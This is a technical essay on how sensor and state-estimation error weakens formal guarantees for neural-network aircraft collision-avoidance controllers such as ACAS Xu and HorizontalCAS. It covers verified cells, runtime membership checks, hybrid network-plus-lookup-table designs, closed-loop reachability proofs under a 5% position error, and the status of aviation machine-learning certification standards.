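# Sensor and state-estimation error when checking whether a learned controller's input is verified

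## What a verified region guarantees, and how measurement error breaks the guarantee

A learned controller is a program, often a small neural network, that takes in a description of a physical situation and outputs a command such as "turn left" or "hold course". Good test results do not show that the controller will behave well everywhere, so engineers use verifiers, tools that prove statements about a network's output over a whole range of inputs at once. The proofs seldom succeed for every input, and the part of the input space where they do is called the verified region. One remedy is a membership check, a runtime test of whether the current input lies in the verified region. The system uses the network's command if it does and switches to a trusted fallback controller otherwise.

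Both the network and the check work from measurements. Let x denote the true physical state and x̂ the estimate of it that sensors and filters produce. The two differ, so x may lie outside the verified region even when x̂ lies inside it. How much the check guarantees depends on how large the difference can be and on exactly what the proof covered. Aircraft collision avoidance is convenient for studying this problem because its networks are small enough to verify and their inputs have plain physical meanings.

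### The collision-avoidance networks

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS II, which issues climb and descend instructions when another aircraft comes too close. The ACAS X family of systems is meant to succeed it, and includes ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft that also advises turns. The designers of ACAS Xu modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to the possible next situations with known probabilities, and computed a score for every advisory at every point of a grid of encounters. The resulting table takes up more than 2 GB, which is a lot of memory for certified avionics. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied 45 small networks, together under 3 MB, that can replace the table. Those networks were an early prototype, but they remain a standard test case. For example, MathWorks uses them to demonstrate current verification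 tools in *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*.

Seven quantities describe an encounter between the aircraft that carries the system (the ownship) and the other one (the intruder). ACAS Xu was still in development and closed to the public when Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, built HorizontalCAS, an open-source imitation with these values:

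| Quantity | Meaning | Values in HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Distance to the intruder | 0 to 50,000 ft |
| Bearing | Direction to the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | −180° to 180° |
| Relative heading | Intruder's heading, measured from the ownship's | −180° to 180° |
| Ownship speed | | 200 ft/s, fixed |
| Intruder speed | | 185 ft/s, fixed |
| Time to loss of vertical separation | Countdown to the moment when only horizontal distance keeps the aircraft apart | 0 to 80 s |
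| Previous advisory | | One of five |

The time to loss of vertical separation and the previous advisory determine which network runs. The other quantities are that network's inputs. The original ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, and those in HorizontalCAS, where the speeds never change, have three. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. In the original networks, a weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

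The 40 HorizontalCAS networks compress a 40.6 MB table to 442 KB and pick the table's advisory 97.9% of the time. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, reached an average of 99.65% with newer networks on the same open-source system. They also store every grid point that a network gets wrong in a small lookup table, which the system consults first. The remaining disagreements are the reason for using proofs and checks.

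### What a verifier proves on a cell

A cell is a box in the input space, defined by an interval of ranges, an interval of bearings, and so on. The verifier takes the network, the cell and a description of the forbidden outputs, and searches the cell for an input that produces one. It can find such an input, called a counterexample, prove that none exists, or run out of time. If it proves that none exists, the network avoids the forbidden outputs at every point in the cell. Katz and colleagues proved in about five hours that one of the 45 networks always advises strong right when the intruder is near and approaching from the left. They also tried to prove that another network, given a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of weak left, always advises either weak left or clear of conflict. After eleven hours, the search found a counterexample.

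Verifying small cells is much faster. Julian and Kochenderfer divided the space of intruder positions and headings into 74.1 million cells and used a verifier to list the advisories each network can give anywhere in each cell. This took 227 hours of processor time.

The property can concern safety directly. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, studied a sister system that advises climbs and descents. For each advisory, they worked out the region of encounters in which it is safe, or in which a later reversal or strengthening can still make it safe. They then checked whether the networks ever issue an advisory outside its region when a better one exists. Of 42,032 queries, 3,957 produced a counterexample.

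### From the estimate to the true state

Suppose that x̂ lies in a cell on which the verifier has proved some property. The network runs on x̂, so the property holds for the network's output regardless of measurement error. But the proof does not establish that the resulting advisory suits the encounter the aircraft is in, because x̂ may differ from the true state.

Closing the gap takes an error bound: a set that contains the difference between estimate and true state, by assumption or by demonstration. Given x̂ and the error bound, the uncertainty set is the set of all true states compatible with both. The required condition is then:

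*The advisory issued on x̂ must be acceptable at every state in the uncertainty set.*

Nobody can tell at runtime which member of the set is the real one, so a guarantee without probabilities cannot ask for less.

How strict this condition is depends largely on what "acceptable" means. If it means "the advisory that the table gives at x", each state has one acceptable advisory (ties aside), and the condition fails wherever the uncertainty set straddles a border between two advisories, even if either would keep the aircraft apart. If it means "safe, or still possible to make safe", as in the regions of Julian and colleagues, a state may have several acceptable advisories, and the uncertainty set can straddle many borders without violating the condition. Agreement with the table is easier to check, and Christensen and colleagues guarantee that property.

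### Two ways to add a margin

Two different constructions ensure the condition holds. Both are called "adding a margin", which can be confusing because one enlarges a box and the other shrinks a box.

Measurement error can be handled offline by widening each cell of true states by the error bound, so that the enlarged cell includes every estimate those states can produce. The verifier then analyses the network on the enlarged cell and must show that every advisory that can occur there is acceptable throughout the original cell. If it succeeds, an aircraft whose true state lies in the original cell receives an acceptable advisory as long as the measurement error stays within the bound. A larger cell takes longer to analyse and tends to contain more advisories, so more proofs fail. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed for a 5% position error, many enlarged cells contained both strong left and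 strong right advisories.

The shrinking happens at runtime, in the membership check. The proofs still cover the original cells, but the check now accepts an estimate only if its whole uncertainty set lies in the verified region. The estimates that pass form the shrunken acceptance region. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, formalize this idea as contraction, which requires a property to hold at every true value within the margin of the measured one. In their flight example, the ownship can fly straight or enter a circle, and it measures the intruder's speed to within a known tolerance. It may choose a manoeuvre only if that manoeuvre's safety condition holds for every speed consistent with the measurement. The choice must also leave the property true around the next measurement, so that the check keeps working as the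 flight continues. All of this assumes that sensor error never exceeds the stated tolerance.

If every enlarged cell in the operating range passes its proof, the system needs no runtime margin. If some cells fail, the system must check at runtime that the whole uncertainty set lies within the cells that passed, to establish that the true state is in one of them.

The stricter check can also pass when the advisory is unverified for the true state, because a verified region is a union of cells and different cells may call for different advisories. Suppose the verifier has proved strong right on one cell, where the intruder approaches from the left, and strong left on the adjoining cell, where it approaches from the right. The estimate falls just inside the strong-right cell, and the uncertainty set extends into the strong-left cell. Every state in the set lies in a verified cell, so the check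 passes and the network issues strong right. If the true state is in the strong-left cell, the aircraft follows an advisory that has not been shown to be suitable there. Counting false acceptances would miss this problem, because a false acceptance usually means a pass while the true state is outside the verified region, and here the true state is inside it.

The repair is to keep a separate region for each advisory, containing the states where that advisory is acceptable, and to test the uncertainty set against the region for the advisory just issued. This check does not depend on the proof about the network, which the designer now uses only to learn how often the network will pass. The check amounts to what researchers call a shield, a map from each state to the actions allowed there. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*,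 apply a shield to a predicted set of states and allow an action only if every state in the set allows it. Sometimes no action qualifies, and the agent is stuck. In their simulated taxiing experiment, requiring the predicted sets to contain the true state more often made the sets larger and the agent more likely to get stuck. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses the history of actions and observations to compute a set of probability distributions over the true state, and allows an action if it is admissible with at least a chosen probability under every distribution in the set.

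### A cell from 5,000 to 6,000 ft

For example, a verified cell might cover ranges of 5,000 to 6,000 ft, with an estimate of 5,900 ft and an error bound of 200 ft in either direction. A plain membership check accepts this estimate, but the uncertainty set runs from 5,700 to 6,100 ft. If the true range is 6,050 ft and the next cell failed verification, this is a false acceptance. To rule this out, the check must accept only estimates from 5,200 to 5,800 ft. It then rejects the estimate of 5,900 ft, and the fallback takes over. If the true range is actually 5,850 ft, this is a false rejection, because the true state is inside the verified region.

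For the same numbers, the enlarged cell runs from 4,800 to 6,200 ft. A proof on it covers every estimate that a true range between 5,000 and 6,000 ft can produce, but it does not justify a runtime check that accepts every estimate up to 6,200 ft. An estimate of 6,150 ft could come from a true range of 6,350 ft, which the proof does not cover. A designer who uses the enlarged cell as the runtime check's acceptance range therefore ends up with a looser check than one with no margin.

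In one dimension, the shrunken interval covers 60% of the cell. With the same relative margin in every dimension and no usable neighbouring cells, about 22% (0.6³) of a three-dimensional cell remains, and about 8% (0.6⁵) of a five-dimensional one. Enlarging the cell by the same margin instead multiplies the volume that the verifier must cover by 2.7 in three dimensions and by 5.4 in five. A cell narrower than twice the error bound has no acceptable estimates left. Julian and Kochenderfer's cells span one degree of relative heading, so a heading error bound of more than half a degree would leave no acceptable estimates in any cell considered on its own.

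The loss is much smaller when neighbouring cells admit the same advisory. If ten such cells in a row, from 5,000 to 15,000 ft, all admit it, the margin applies only at the two ends and 96% of the interval remains. The 22% and 8% figures are for isolated cells. In practice, the loss depends on the size and shape of the region in which one advisory remains acceptable, and small cells don't increase it if the check can join them.

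Rounding can cause as much harm as sensor error. Christensen and colleagues map each runtime state to the nearest grid point, so their guarantee of 100% correct output holds only for the discretised inputs. An earlier design, which verified its network box by box, also covered the space between grid points. Christensen and colleagues' grid has neighbouring range points at 5,000 and 7,000 ft. If the true range is 6,100 ft but the estimate is 5,900 ft, the system rounds to 5,000 ft instead of 7,000 ft, so a 200 ft measurement error selects an advisory computed for a point 2,000 ft from the correct one. Even when a measurement of 5,900 ft is exact, the system uses the advisory for 5,000 ft, and an error bound that covers only the sensors would omit this 900 ft difference.

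### Measurement in published guarantees

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveys 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on the control, verification and runtime assurance of cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software. It distinguishes abstract guarantees, which hold for a model, from operational guarantees, which hold for the deployed machine, and treats assumptions as the link between them. In these terms, a proof about a cell is an abstract guarantee, and it applies to an aircraft only if its assumptions hold, including the error bound.

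Authors seldom write that assumption down. Of the labels given to the survey's 423 assumptions, 8.5% are for sensing and perception and 53.8% are for modelling. The surveyors write that many analyses "implicitly assume accurate and reliable sensing". Exceptions include a 2021 paper by Yang and Ozay, which proves safety on the explicit condition that at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing. The 8.5% may be somewhat low, since the surveyors labelled by hand and warn that their broad category for system abstraction could have absorbed some assumptions about sensors. They ask authors to state bounds on noise, dropouts and latency, and to report how the guarantee changes as those bounds tighten or relax.

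## A hybrid ACAS Xu controller that checks whether its input lies in a verified box

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, de Grancey and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that combines a network, a membership check and a fallback. The designers wanted to shrink the ACAS Xu lookup tables, which would take up 4 GB on board an aircraft, without changing the advisories. The tables belong to a standard that the aviation authorities recognise, so the designers treat them as the requirement and count the network as correct wherever it gives the table's advisory.

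The controller runs once a second. A check module finds the box that contains the current input. If the designers proved that the network follows the table in that box, the network picks the advisory. Otherwise the controller looks the advisory up in a stored extract of the original table, which the designers call the safety net.

### Proving the boxes

Damour and colleagues trained their networks on the whole table and encouraged overfitting, since a network that only has to reproduce a known table is never given unseen data. Abrupt changes in the table's costs make the training difficult. Below a range of 5,000 ft, the cost of an advisory can jump from 0 to 15,000, and small networks fit such jumps badly. The advisories also vary more at short range. Above 10,000 ft, 95% of them are clear of conflict, while below 5,000 ft only 15% are, with 38% strong left and 36% strong right. Accuracy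 fell as the range shrank. Damour and colleagues kept two network shapes, one with hidden layers of 50 neurons each (regular50) and one whose layers narrow from 128 neurons to 16 (decreasing128), and compared them with the older networks of Katz and colleagues.

The values at which the table stores its entries form a grid, and neighbouring grid values bound the boxes. For a box *l*, let NN(*l*) be the set of advisories that the network can give anywhere in the box, and LUT(*l*) the set that the table gives. The designers' Property 1 is then:

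*NN(l) ⊆ LUT(l)*

The table has entries only at the corners of a box, so LUT(*l*) contains the corner advisories. In 87% of the boxes all corners agree, and a network that satisfies Property 1 there gives the table's advisory at every point. In the other boxes the corners have different advisories, and the network may give any of them anywhere in the box. For example, if one corner has strong left and another has strong right, the network could give strong left next to the strong right corner and the box would still pass. Damour and colleagues describe the controller's output as identical to the table's, which is true for the 87% but slightly overstated for the rest.

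The proof has two stages. DeepPoly, a fast verifier, first computes a set that contains every output the network can produce on the box, and usually some that it can't. If the whole set satisfies Property 1, the box passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the outputs that violate the property. The remaining boxes go to Reluplex or Planet, slower solvers that analyze the network exactly. DeepPoly took 14 to 16 minutes for each network design, and the solvers took another 48 to 63 hours. DeepPoly quickly settled the boxes where the costs of the advisories lie far apart, but most of the boxes where ACAS Xu orders a turn needed the slower solvers.

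All this covers only a slice of the table. The full space has 36.784 million boxes in five dimensions. The designers fixed the time to loss of vertical separation at zero, the ownship's speed at 438 ft/s and the intruder's at 414 ft/s, which left 304,000 boxes in three dimensions: range, bearing and relative heading. The full count is 121 times as large, which fits the table's layout. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve grid values for each speed, which gives eleven intervals per speed and 121 combinations for the two speeds.

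The controller stores each failed box as two opposite corners, which takes six four-byte numbers, or 24 bytes. The failed boxes take up 974 kB for the older networks, 4.1 kB for regular50 and 4.0 kB for decreasing128. That makes about 40,600 failures for the older networks (13% of the boxes) and about 170 for each of the newer ones. Christensen and colleagues instead report 162 kB and 39 kB for the newer designs, which would mean roughly 6,750 and 1,600 failures, or 2.2% and 0.5%. The discrepancy matters little for memory but more for how often the fallback runs. The 24 bytes record only where a box lies, so storing its table entries takes additional memory.

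### Sensor error: the hybrid follows the table at the estimate

Property 1 compares a network with a table on the same input, so it doesn't involve measurement error. The following is an inference from the design, not a claim by Damour and colleagues.

The check module, the network and the stored extract all receive x̂. If x̂ lies in a verified box, the network gives an advisory that the table has at a corner of that box. If x̂ lies in a failed box, the extract supplies the advisory for x̂. In both cases the controller does roughly what the full table would have done with the same measurement, so it inherits whatever tolerance to noise the table has. (This holds for a system that looks up a single state. The operational ACAS X weighs the costs of several possible states, and Property 1 constrains only the winning advisory.)

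A false acceptance does little harm by itself here. If the true state x is in a failed box and the estimate x̂ is in a verified box next to it, the check passes, but the network still follows the table at x̂. The controller never checks whether the table gives the same advisory at x and x̂.

For example, an intruder may be slightly to the left of the ownship's nose while the sensors place it slightly to the right. The table's advisory is strong right for the true position and strong left for the measured one. If the measured position is in a verified box, the network issues strong left. If it is in a failed box, the controller switches to the table, which also issues strong left. The fallback protects against errors in the network but not errors in its input. To help with a bad measurement, a fallback would need data from other sensors or a rule that accounts for the whole uncertainty set.

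### A proof for two exact speeds

The proofs hold for an ownship at 438 ft/s and an intruder at 414 ft/s, about 260 and 245 knots. Real speeds vary and sensors measure them with some error, so the uncertainty set has width in both speed dimensions, where the verified boxes have zero width. Strictly speaking, no uncertainty set that includes speed error fits inside the verified region.

An implementer could pass the measured speeds to the network, but then no proof covers its output. Passing the constants 438 and 414 instead keeps the proofs valid, but the network then follows the table for those speeds rather than the real ones.

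Damour and colleagues justify the slice by saying that these speeds are the worst case most of the time, and that decisions are similar when an aircraft flies slower. That seems a fair reason to start with this slice, but it is not enough to extend the guarantee to other speeds. "Most of the time" allows exceptions that are not listed, and "similar" is a weaker condition than the inclusion that Property 1 requires. The justification also omits faster aircraft, and the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots, according to Christensen and colleagues.

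A slower ownship isn't always safer, either. In the slice, the ownship is 24 ft/s faster than the intruder, so an intruder directly behind it on the same heading falls back. If the ownship is flying 30 ft/s slower than assumed, the intruder instead gains on it at 6 ft/s. Boniol and colleagues proved on the exact tables that ACAS Xu advises clear of conflict when an intruder between 8,500 and 62,000 ft behind, on nearly the same heading, is no faster than the ownship. A modest measurement error can hide the fact that this speed condition doesn't hold. An intruder gaining 6 ft/s is hardly urgent, and the advisory may well stay the same, but the proofs for the slice do not establish that it does.

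The table is finite, so the designers could check every case. For each combination of range, bearing and relative heading, a program would compare the advisory at the chosen speeds with the advisory at all 144 pairs of grid speeds and list the exceptions. Verifying the network on all the five-dimensional boxes would be more thorough but far slower. There are 121 times as many boxes, so at the same time per box the slow solvers would need eight to ten months on the same hardware instead of 48 to 63 hours, and boxes with more dimensions usually take longer to verify.

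### From a point check to a set check

Suppose now that the boxes do cover the speeds, and that an error bound is available for every input. The design extends to uncertain inputs as follows (again an extension that Damour and colleagues do not propose):

1. Form the uncertainty set around x̂ and list every box that overlaps it.
2. Confirm that every listed box passed Property 1.
3. Run the network on x̂ and confirm that its advisory belongs to LUT(*l*) for every listed box *l*.

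If the error bound holds, the true state is in one of the listed boxes, so the advisory is one that the table gives at a corner of the box containing the true state. This is what Property 1 requires, but applied to the true state instead of the estimate.

If the advisory belongs to LUT(*l*) for every listed box, the guarantee follows even where the network failed its proof. Checking only that the boxes passed is not enough, because neighbouring boxes can pass with different advisories. The advisory test requires storing the set LUT(*l*) for every box at five bits each, which takes 190 kB for the 304,000 boxes of the slice and 23 MB for the full 36.784 million.

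The check can use the proofs to avoid this storage. Every advisory the network gives in a box that passed belongs to LUT(*l*). The check can therefore run the network at one point in each listed box, and if every result matches the advisory at x̂, that advisory is allowed in all of them. The check may reject some advisories that a stored set would have permitted, but it never accepts one that is not allowed in all the listed boxes.

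In one dimension, an uncertainty interval narrower than a box overlaps one or two boxes. If the estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere in a box, the average number of boxes the interval overlaps is one plus the interval's width divided by the box's width. The box sizes and error bounds below are made up for illustration, though 10° is close to the real spacing of the angles.

| Input | Box width | Error bound | Width of uncertainty interval | Boxes overlapped, average | Boxes overlapped, most |
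|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1,000 ft | ±200 ft | 400 ft | 1.4 | 2 |
| Bearing | 10° | ±2° | 4° | 1.4 | 2 |
| Relative heading | 10° | ±3° | 6° | 1.6 | 2 |
| Ownship speed | 100 ft/s | ±15 ft/s | 30 ft/s | 1.3 | 2 |
| Intruder speed | 100 ft/s | ±15 ft/s | 30 ft/s | 1.3 | 2 |

The box counts for the individual inputs multiply. With the first three inputs, the set overlaps 3.1 boxes on average and at most 8, and with all five it overlaps 5.3 on average and at most 32. It stays within a single box only 14% of the time with three inputs and 7% with five. If the range boxes are only 100 ft wide, as a designer might want when the aircraft are close together, the same 400 ft interval can overlap five of them, and the maximum rises to 20 boxes with three inputs and 80 with five.

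Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. Boniol and colleagues timed the older networks on a BeagleBone Green, a small embedded computer, at 0.51 milliseconds per run on average and 16 milliseconds at worst. Thirty-two runs would take about 16 milliseconds on average and about half a second at worst, which fits within the one-second cycle. Eighty runs could exceed the cycle if each took 16 milliseconds.

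Rejection is the more serious drawback, but the layout of the boxes helps. If the uncertainty set contains at most one grid value in each dimension, it overlaps at most two neighbouring boxes per dimension, and all the listed boxes share at least one corner. The table's advisory at that corner belongs to LUT(*l*) for every listed box, so at least one advisory always passes, though the network may not produce it.

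Suppose the table's advisories at four neighbouring grid points in a row are strong right, strong right, strong left and strong left. These points bound three boxes: the first allows only strong right, the second allows both advisories, and the third allows only strong left. If the estimate is in the second box and the uncertainty set extends into the first, the network may issue strong left, which the first box doesn't allow. The check rejects it, and the controller can fall back on strong right, the advisory at the corner the two boxes share, which both allow. This is a better fallback than the table's advisory at x̂, and it needs no new sensor. If the uncertainty set extends into all three boxes, no advisory is allowed in all of them, so the method provides no fallback.

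Coarse boxes thus make the check easier to pass, but the resulting guarantee is weak. Passing guarantees only that the table has this advisory at some corner of the true state's box, and in a box 2,000 ft long, that corner can be far from the aircraft. Finer boxes strengthen the guarantee but cause more rejections. Widening the boxes before verification, the other way to add a margin, has the same trade-off.

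The shape of the uncertainty set also matters, because separate intervals for each input treat the errors as unrelated when they are often related. Christensen and colleagues assume that both aircraft broadcast their positions. The ownship then calculates the bearing and the relative heading by subtracting its own heading, so an error in that heading shifts both angles by the same amount. If this were the only error in the two angles, their uncertainty set would be a diagonal line instead of a rectangle, and it would cross at most three of the four boxes around a corner. The maximum number of boxes crossed would drop from 8 to 6 in three dimensions and from 32 to 24 in five. Liu, in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, similarly argues that sensor inputs are often strongly correlated, so a box built from their separate ranges is too conservative as an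 input domain for verification. He proposes the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points, which current verification tools can handle directly.

### Later versions of the architecture

The small memory figures from 2021 depend heavily on the slice. Boniol and colleagues, drawing on a 2023 thesis by Arthur Clavière, one of the hybrid's designers, put the networks and safety net together at about 65 MB per table when only one of the table's parameters is fixed. That is much less than the original's 944 MB per table, but far more than a few kilobytes of failed boxes.

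They also found that five of the older networks matched the table on 92% to 99% of the grid points where the table's advisory is "clear of conflict", but only on 57% to 70% of the points where it orders a turn. A hybrid built on such networks would switch to the table mostly in real conflicts, where a wrong estimate does the most damage.

Their own proposal replaces the network with a binary decision diagram, which encodes the table as a graph of yes-or-no tests and stores identical branches only once. The diagram takes up 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table and returns the table's advisory at every grid point, so there is no approximation to check. But it still uses a single estimate and rounds it to the nearest grid point, so it doesn't account for sensor error. It also stores winning advisories without their costs, so it can't handle encounters with several intruders, where ACAS Xu has to combine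 costs.

Boniol and colleagues used the exact tables in this form to test the ten properties that Katz and colleagues had posed for the networks. Four of the properties fail on at least one of the five tables. The researchers do not firmly conclude whether the tables or the properties are at fault. Either answer is awkward for a design that takes the table as its requirement, because the hybrid reproduces the table's behaviour whether or not an expert would want it.

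Christensen and colleagues store individual wrong grid points instead of failed boxes. Their horizontal system needs 4.76 MiB and their vertical one 222.83 MiB, nearly all of it for the lookup table. They caution that both are reduced versions. At a comparable spacing, the full ACAS Xu envelope would have about 1.2 billion states for each part of the system, compared with 53,792 in theirs.

### The aviation standard for machine learning

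Damour and colleagues wrote their certification argument for a standard that still does not exist. In 2019, two aviation standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, set up a joint committee (WG-114 at EUROCAE, G-34 at SAE). Its main document, called both ED-324 and ARP6983, describes how to develop and assure aircraft and air-traffic equipment that contains machine learning. Damour and colleagues followed the committee's draft process and presented their argument as an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to claims, with 120 elements. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* later turned this reasoning into reusable patterns based on the committee's work and applied them to ACAS Xu.

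The target publication date for ED-324 has moved several times. In mid-2025, EUROCAE was aiming for the end of that year. By August 2025, the target was June 2026. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), the committee's slides, gave that date and reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

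The first issue of the standard will cover only models that are trained offline on labelled data and do not change in service, and only up to design assurance level C. These levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, report that the committee has not yet agreed on guidance for levels A and B. A collision-avoidance network at either of those levels would fall outside the standard, and Christensen and colleagues describe the possible result of a wrong advisory as catastrophic. The European regulator, EASA, also won't lower the level just because the network is one component of a larger system, such as a hybrid controller.

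It is unclear where this process should handle sensor error. The committee's slides treat sensor failures as random hardware failures, which conventional safety assessment covers. In its guidance, EASA asks for robustness to small input perturbations, and the American regulator, the FAA, wants applicants to specify how much the output changes when the input does. Such requirements would limit how strongly a network reacts to noise. But a network that copies the table faithfully must switch advisories abruptly where the table does, so some small perturbations will always change its output. The applicant has to show separately that these changes are harmless.

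According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the document focuses too much on the development process and too little on testing the finished model, while EASA worries that it will arrive too late for EASA's own rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA published its first proposal for AI in aviation in November 2025, closed the comment period in March 2026, and had not yet published its responses in September. A further proposal is to adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

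## Enlarging a collision-avoidance network's cells by a 5% position error

The hybrid controller's proofs concern one advisory at a time, but a collision-avoidance system issues a new advisory every second, and a poor one may do no harm if the next one corrects it. In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer analysed HorizontalCAS as a closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore the network's next input. They proved that the aircraft stay apart when measurements are exact, but the proof failed when they allowed for a 5% position error.

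### From single cells to whole encounters

The analysis computes which cells an encounter can reach, in one-second steps. It is meant to rule out a near midair collision, defined here as a horizontal distance below 500 ft once the aircraft have lost vertical separation.

1. Divide the space of relative positions and headings into cells. For each cell *c* and each network, use a verifier to find the set A(*c*) of advisories that the network can give somewhere in the cell.
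2. Mark every cell in which an encounter can begin as reachable.
3. For each reachable cell *c* and each advisory in A(*c*), compute a box containing every relative position and heading that can follow one second later, given limits on how fast each aircraft turns.
4. Mark every cell that overlaps one of these boxes as reachable at the next second. Add the cells at the edge of sensor range, where a new intruder can appear.
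5. Repeat steps 3 and 4. If a near midair collision becomes reachable, the proof fails. If the set of reachable cells stops changing, it will stay the same for all later seconds, and the proof is complete.

For this analysis, Julian and Kochenderfer trained networks that take the intruder's position as a distance ahead (x) and a distance to the side (y), because range and bearing gave much looser boxes in step 3. Checking every combination of the 74.1 million cells, 40 networks and five advisories required 14.8 billion queries. The verifier, ReluVal, is fast on small boxes and processed them in 227 hours of processor time, or about 18,000 per second.

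Every approximation errs toward including too much. The analysis treats each advisory in A(*c*) as possible at every point of the cell, and it counts a whole cell as reachable even if a box touches only one corner. The reachable set therefore contains every state the model can reach, plus some it can't. If this larger set contains no near midair collision, the modelled system is safe.

### The result with exact measurements

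The proof succeeded with a separation of 1,046 ft, about twice the required distance. The reachable set settled 115 seconds after the loss of vertical separation. In the model, the ownship flies at 200 ft/s and turns at exactly 1.5 or 3.5 degrees per second when the network outputs a turn command. The intruder flies straight at 185 ft/s.

Relaxing these assumptions with a slight tolerance on the turn rates removed the margin and made a near midair collision reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer then trained networks that alert more often and proved them safe with a turn-rate tolerance of 0.2 degrees per second. They could not prove safety for an intruder as fast as the ownship.

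Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) object in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* that an earlier method for ACAS Xu, apparently this one, checks the aircraft only at separate instants. The criticism is fair, but the result here still holds. Two aircraft meeting head-on get 385 ft closer between checks, and every moment is within half a second of a check, so their separation can drop at most 193 ft below the proved value, which leaves about 853 ft.

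### Where the 5% enters

Measurement error changes only step 1, where the verifier now analyses the enlarged cell. Step 3 still starts from the original cell, because the aircraft fly from their true positions.

Julian and Kochenderfer moved the x and y bounds of each cell outward by 5% of the range to the cell's centre. The table shows the effect on a cell 100 ft square, a size chosen for illustration.

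| Range to cell centre | Widening on each side | Enlarged cell | Increase in area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft | 50 ft | 200 ft square | 4 times |
| 5,000 ft | 250 ft | 600 ft square | 36 times |
| 20,000 ft | 1,000 ft | 2,100 ft square | 441 times |

Far from the ownship, a designer can use coarser cells, which grow by a smaller factor. A cell 500 ft square at 20,000 ft becomes 2,500 ft square, or 25 times the area.

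From the ownship, a sideways error of 5% of the distance to the intruder is about 2.9° of bearing at any range. The 5% rule therefore suits a sensor whose main weakness is measuring angles better than it suits a position broadcast by the intruder. A satellite-navigation error of 100 ft doesn't shrink as the aircraft approach each other, but at 1,000 ft the rule allows for only 50 ft. The test also assumed no error in relative heading, either aircraft's speed or the time to loss of vertical separation.

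The widening at long range may matter less than its size suggests. In a separate calculation with exact sensing, Julian and Kochenderfer asked how long the system could ignore an intruder and still avoid it. By their formula, the proof succeeded when the system began to react to an intruder 11,600 ft directly ahead, and failed at 10,000 ft. If decisions at longer range do not affect safety, a designer could tolerate large errors there. But at 11,600 ft, a 5% error is 580 ft on each side.

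### Why the proof failed

ReluVal took about a hundred times as long on the enlarged cells, which would turn 227 hours into more than two and a half years on one processor. A large cluster could handle that computation. The main obstacle was that many enlarged cells contained both strong left and strong right advisories, whatever the previous advisory had been.

Suppose the intruder is approaching head-on, close to the border between the strong left and strong right advisories. The analysis must include strong left, because some position estimate within 5% produces it. One second later the ownship has turned 3.5° to the left, and if the new cell also allows both advisories, the analysis must include strong right. The sequence left, right, right, left returns the ownship to its original heading and track after four seconds, and moves it no more than about 12 ft to the side. The analysis can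 repeat this sequence until the aircraft meet. A steady strong turn would carry the ownship more than 3,000 ft sideways in 26 seconds.

The system takes the previous advisory as an input in order to discourage such behaviour, and the table's designers also penalised reversals. The error was large enough to overcome both measures, at least in the analysis.

This would happen in flight only if the measurement error kept changing sides at the right moments. A plain error bound allows that because it limits the size of each error but not how the error changes over time. Real errors often persist. A sensor that places the intruder 200 ft too far left will probably do much the same a second later, and the network will then keep turning the aircraft the same way.

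The failed proof also doesn't show that an adversary who chose the errors could cause a collision. A cell may allow both strong left and strong right even though no single true position in it allows both, because strong left may require an estimate beyond one edge of the cell and strong right an estimate beyond the opposite edge. The boxes and whole cells used in steps 3 and 4 then add positions that the aircraft cannot reach, and these positions accumulate over the encounter.

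Cell size alone can determine whether the analysis reaches a proof. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues (2020) later applied the same method to networks for ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. The analysis was inconclusive with 6.86 million cells, but with 34.6 million smaller cells it proved a separation of 1,000 ft for the same networks. Showing that a system is dangerous requires finding a specific starting point and a specific sequence of errors within the bound, then simulating the collision.

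Smaller cells would help less with the 5% error, because at 5,000 ft an enlarged cell is always more than 500 ft wide, however small the original. Splitting cells removes the artificial combinations within them, but if the estimates for one true position fall on both sides of a border between two advisories, both advisories remain possible.

### Blocking the reversals

Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalizing reversals more heavily when computing the table, or adding a rule that prevents repeated reversals in flight. They had already tested such a rule on VerticalCAS, their system for climbs and descents, with a pilot who reacts up to three seconds late. Without the rule, the network could advise a descent below an intruder, then reverse to a climb after the aircraft, still following an older advisory, climbed past the intruder. This could happen repeatedly. The rule counts reversals and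 keeps the previous advisory whenever the network would reverse a second time. They found no near midair collisions when they analyzed the system with the rule. They propose the remedy for HorizontalCAS with sensor error but don't report a proof.

With either remedy, the sensor can still be off by up to 5%, and an estimate can still fall on the wrong side of a border. But both remedies change how the controller responds, so the designer has to run the closed-loop analysis again, this time keeping track of earlier reversals.

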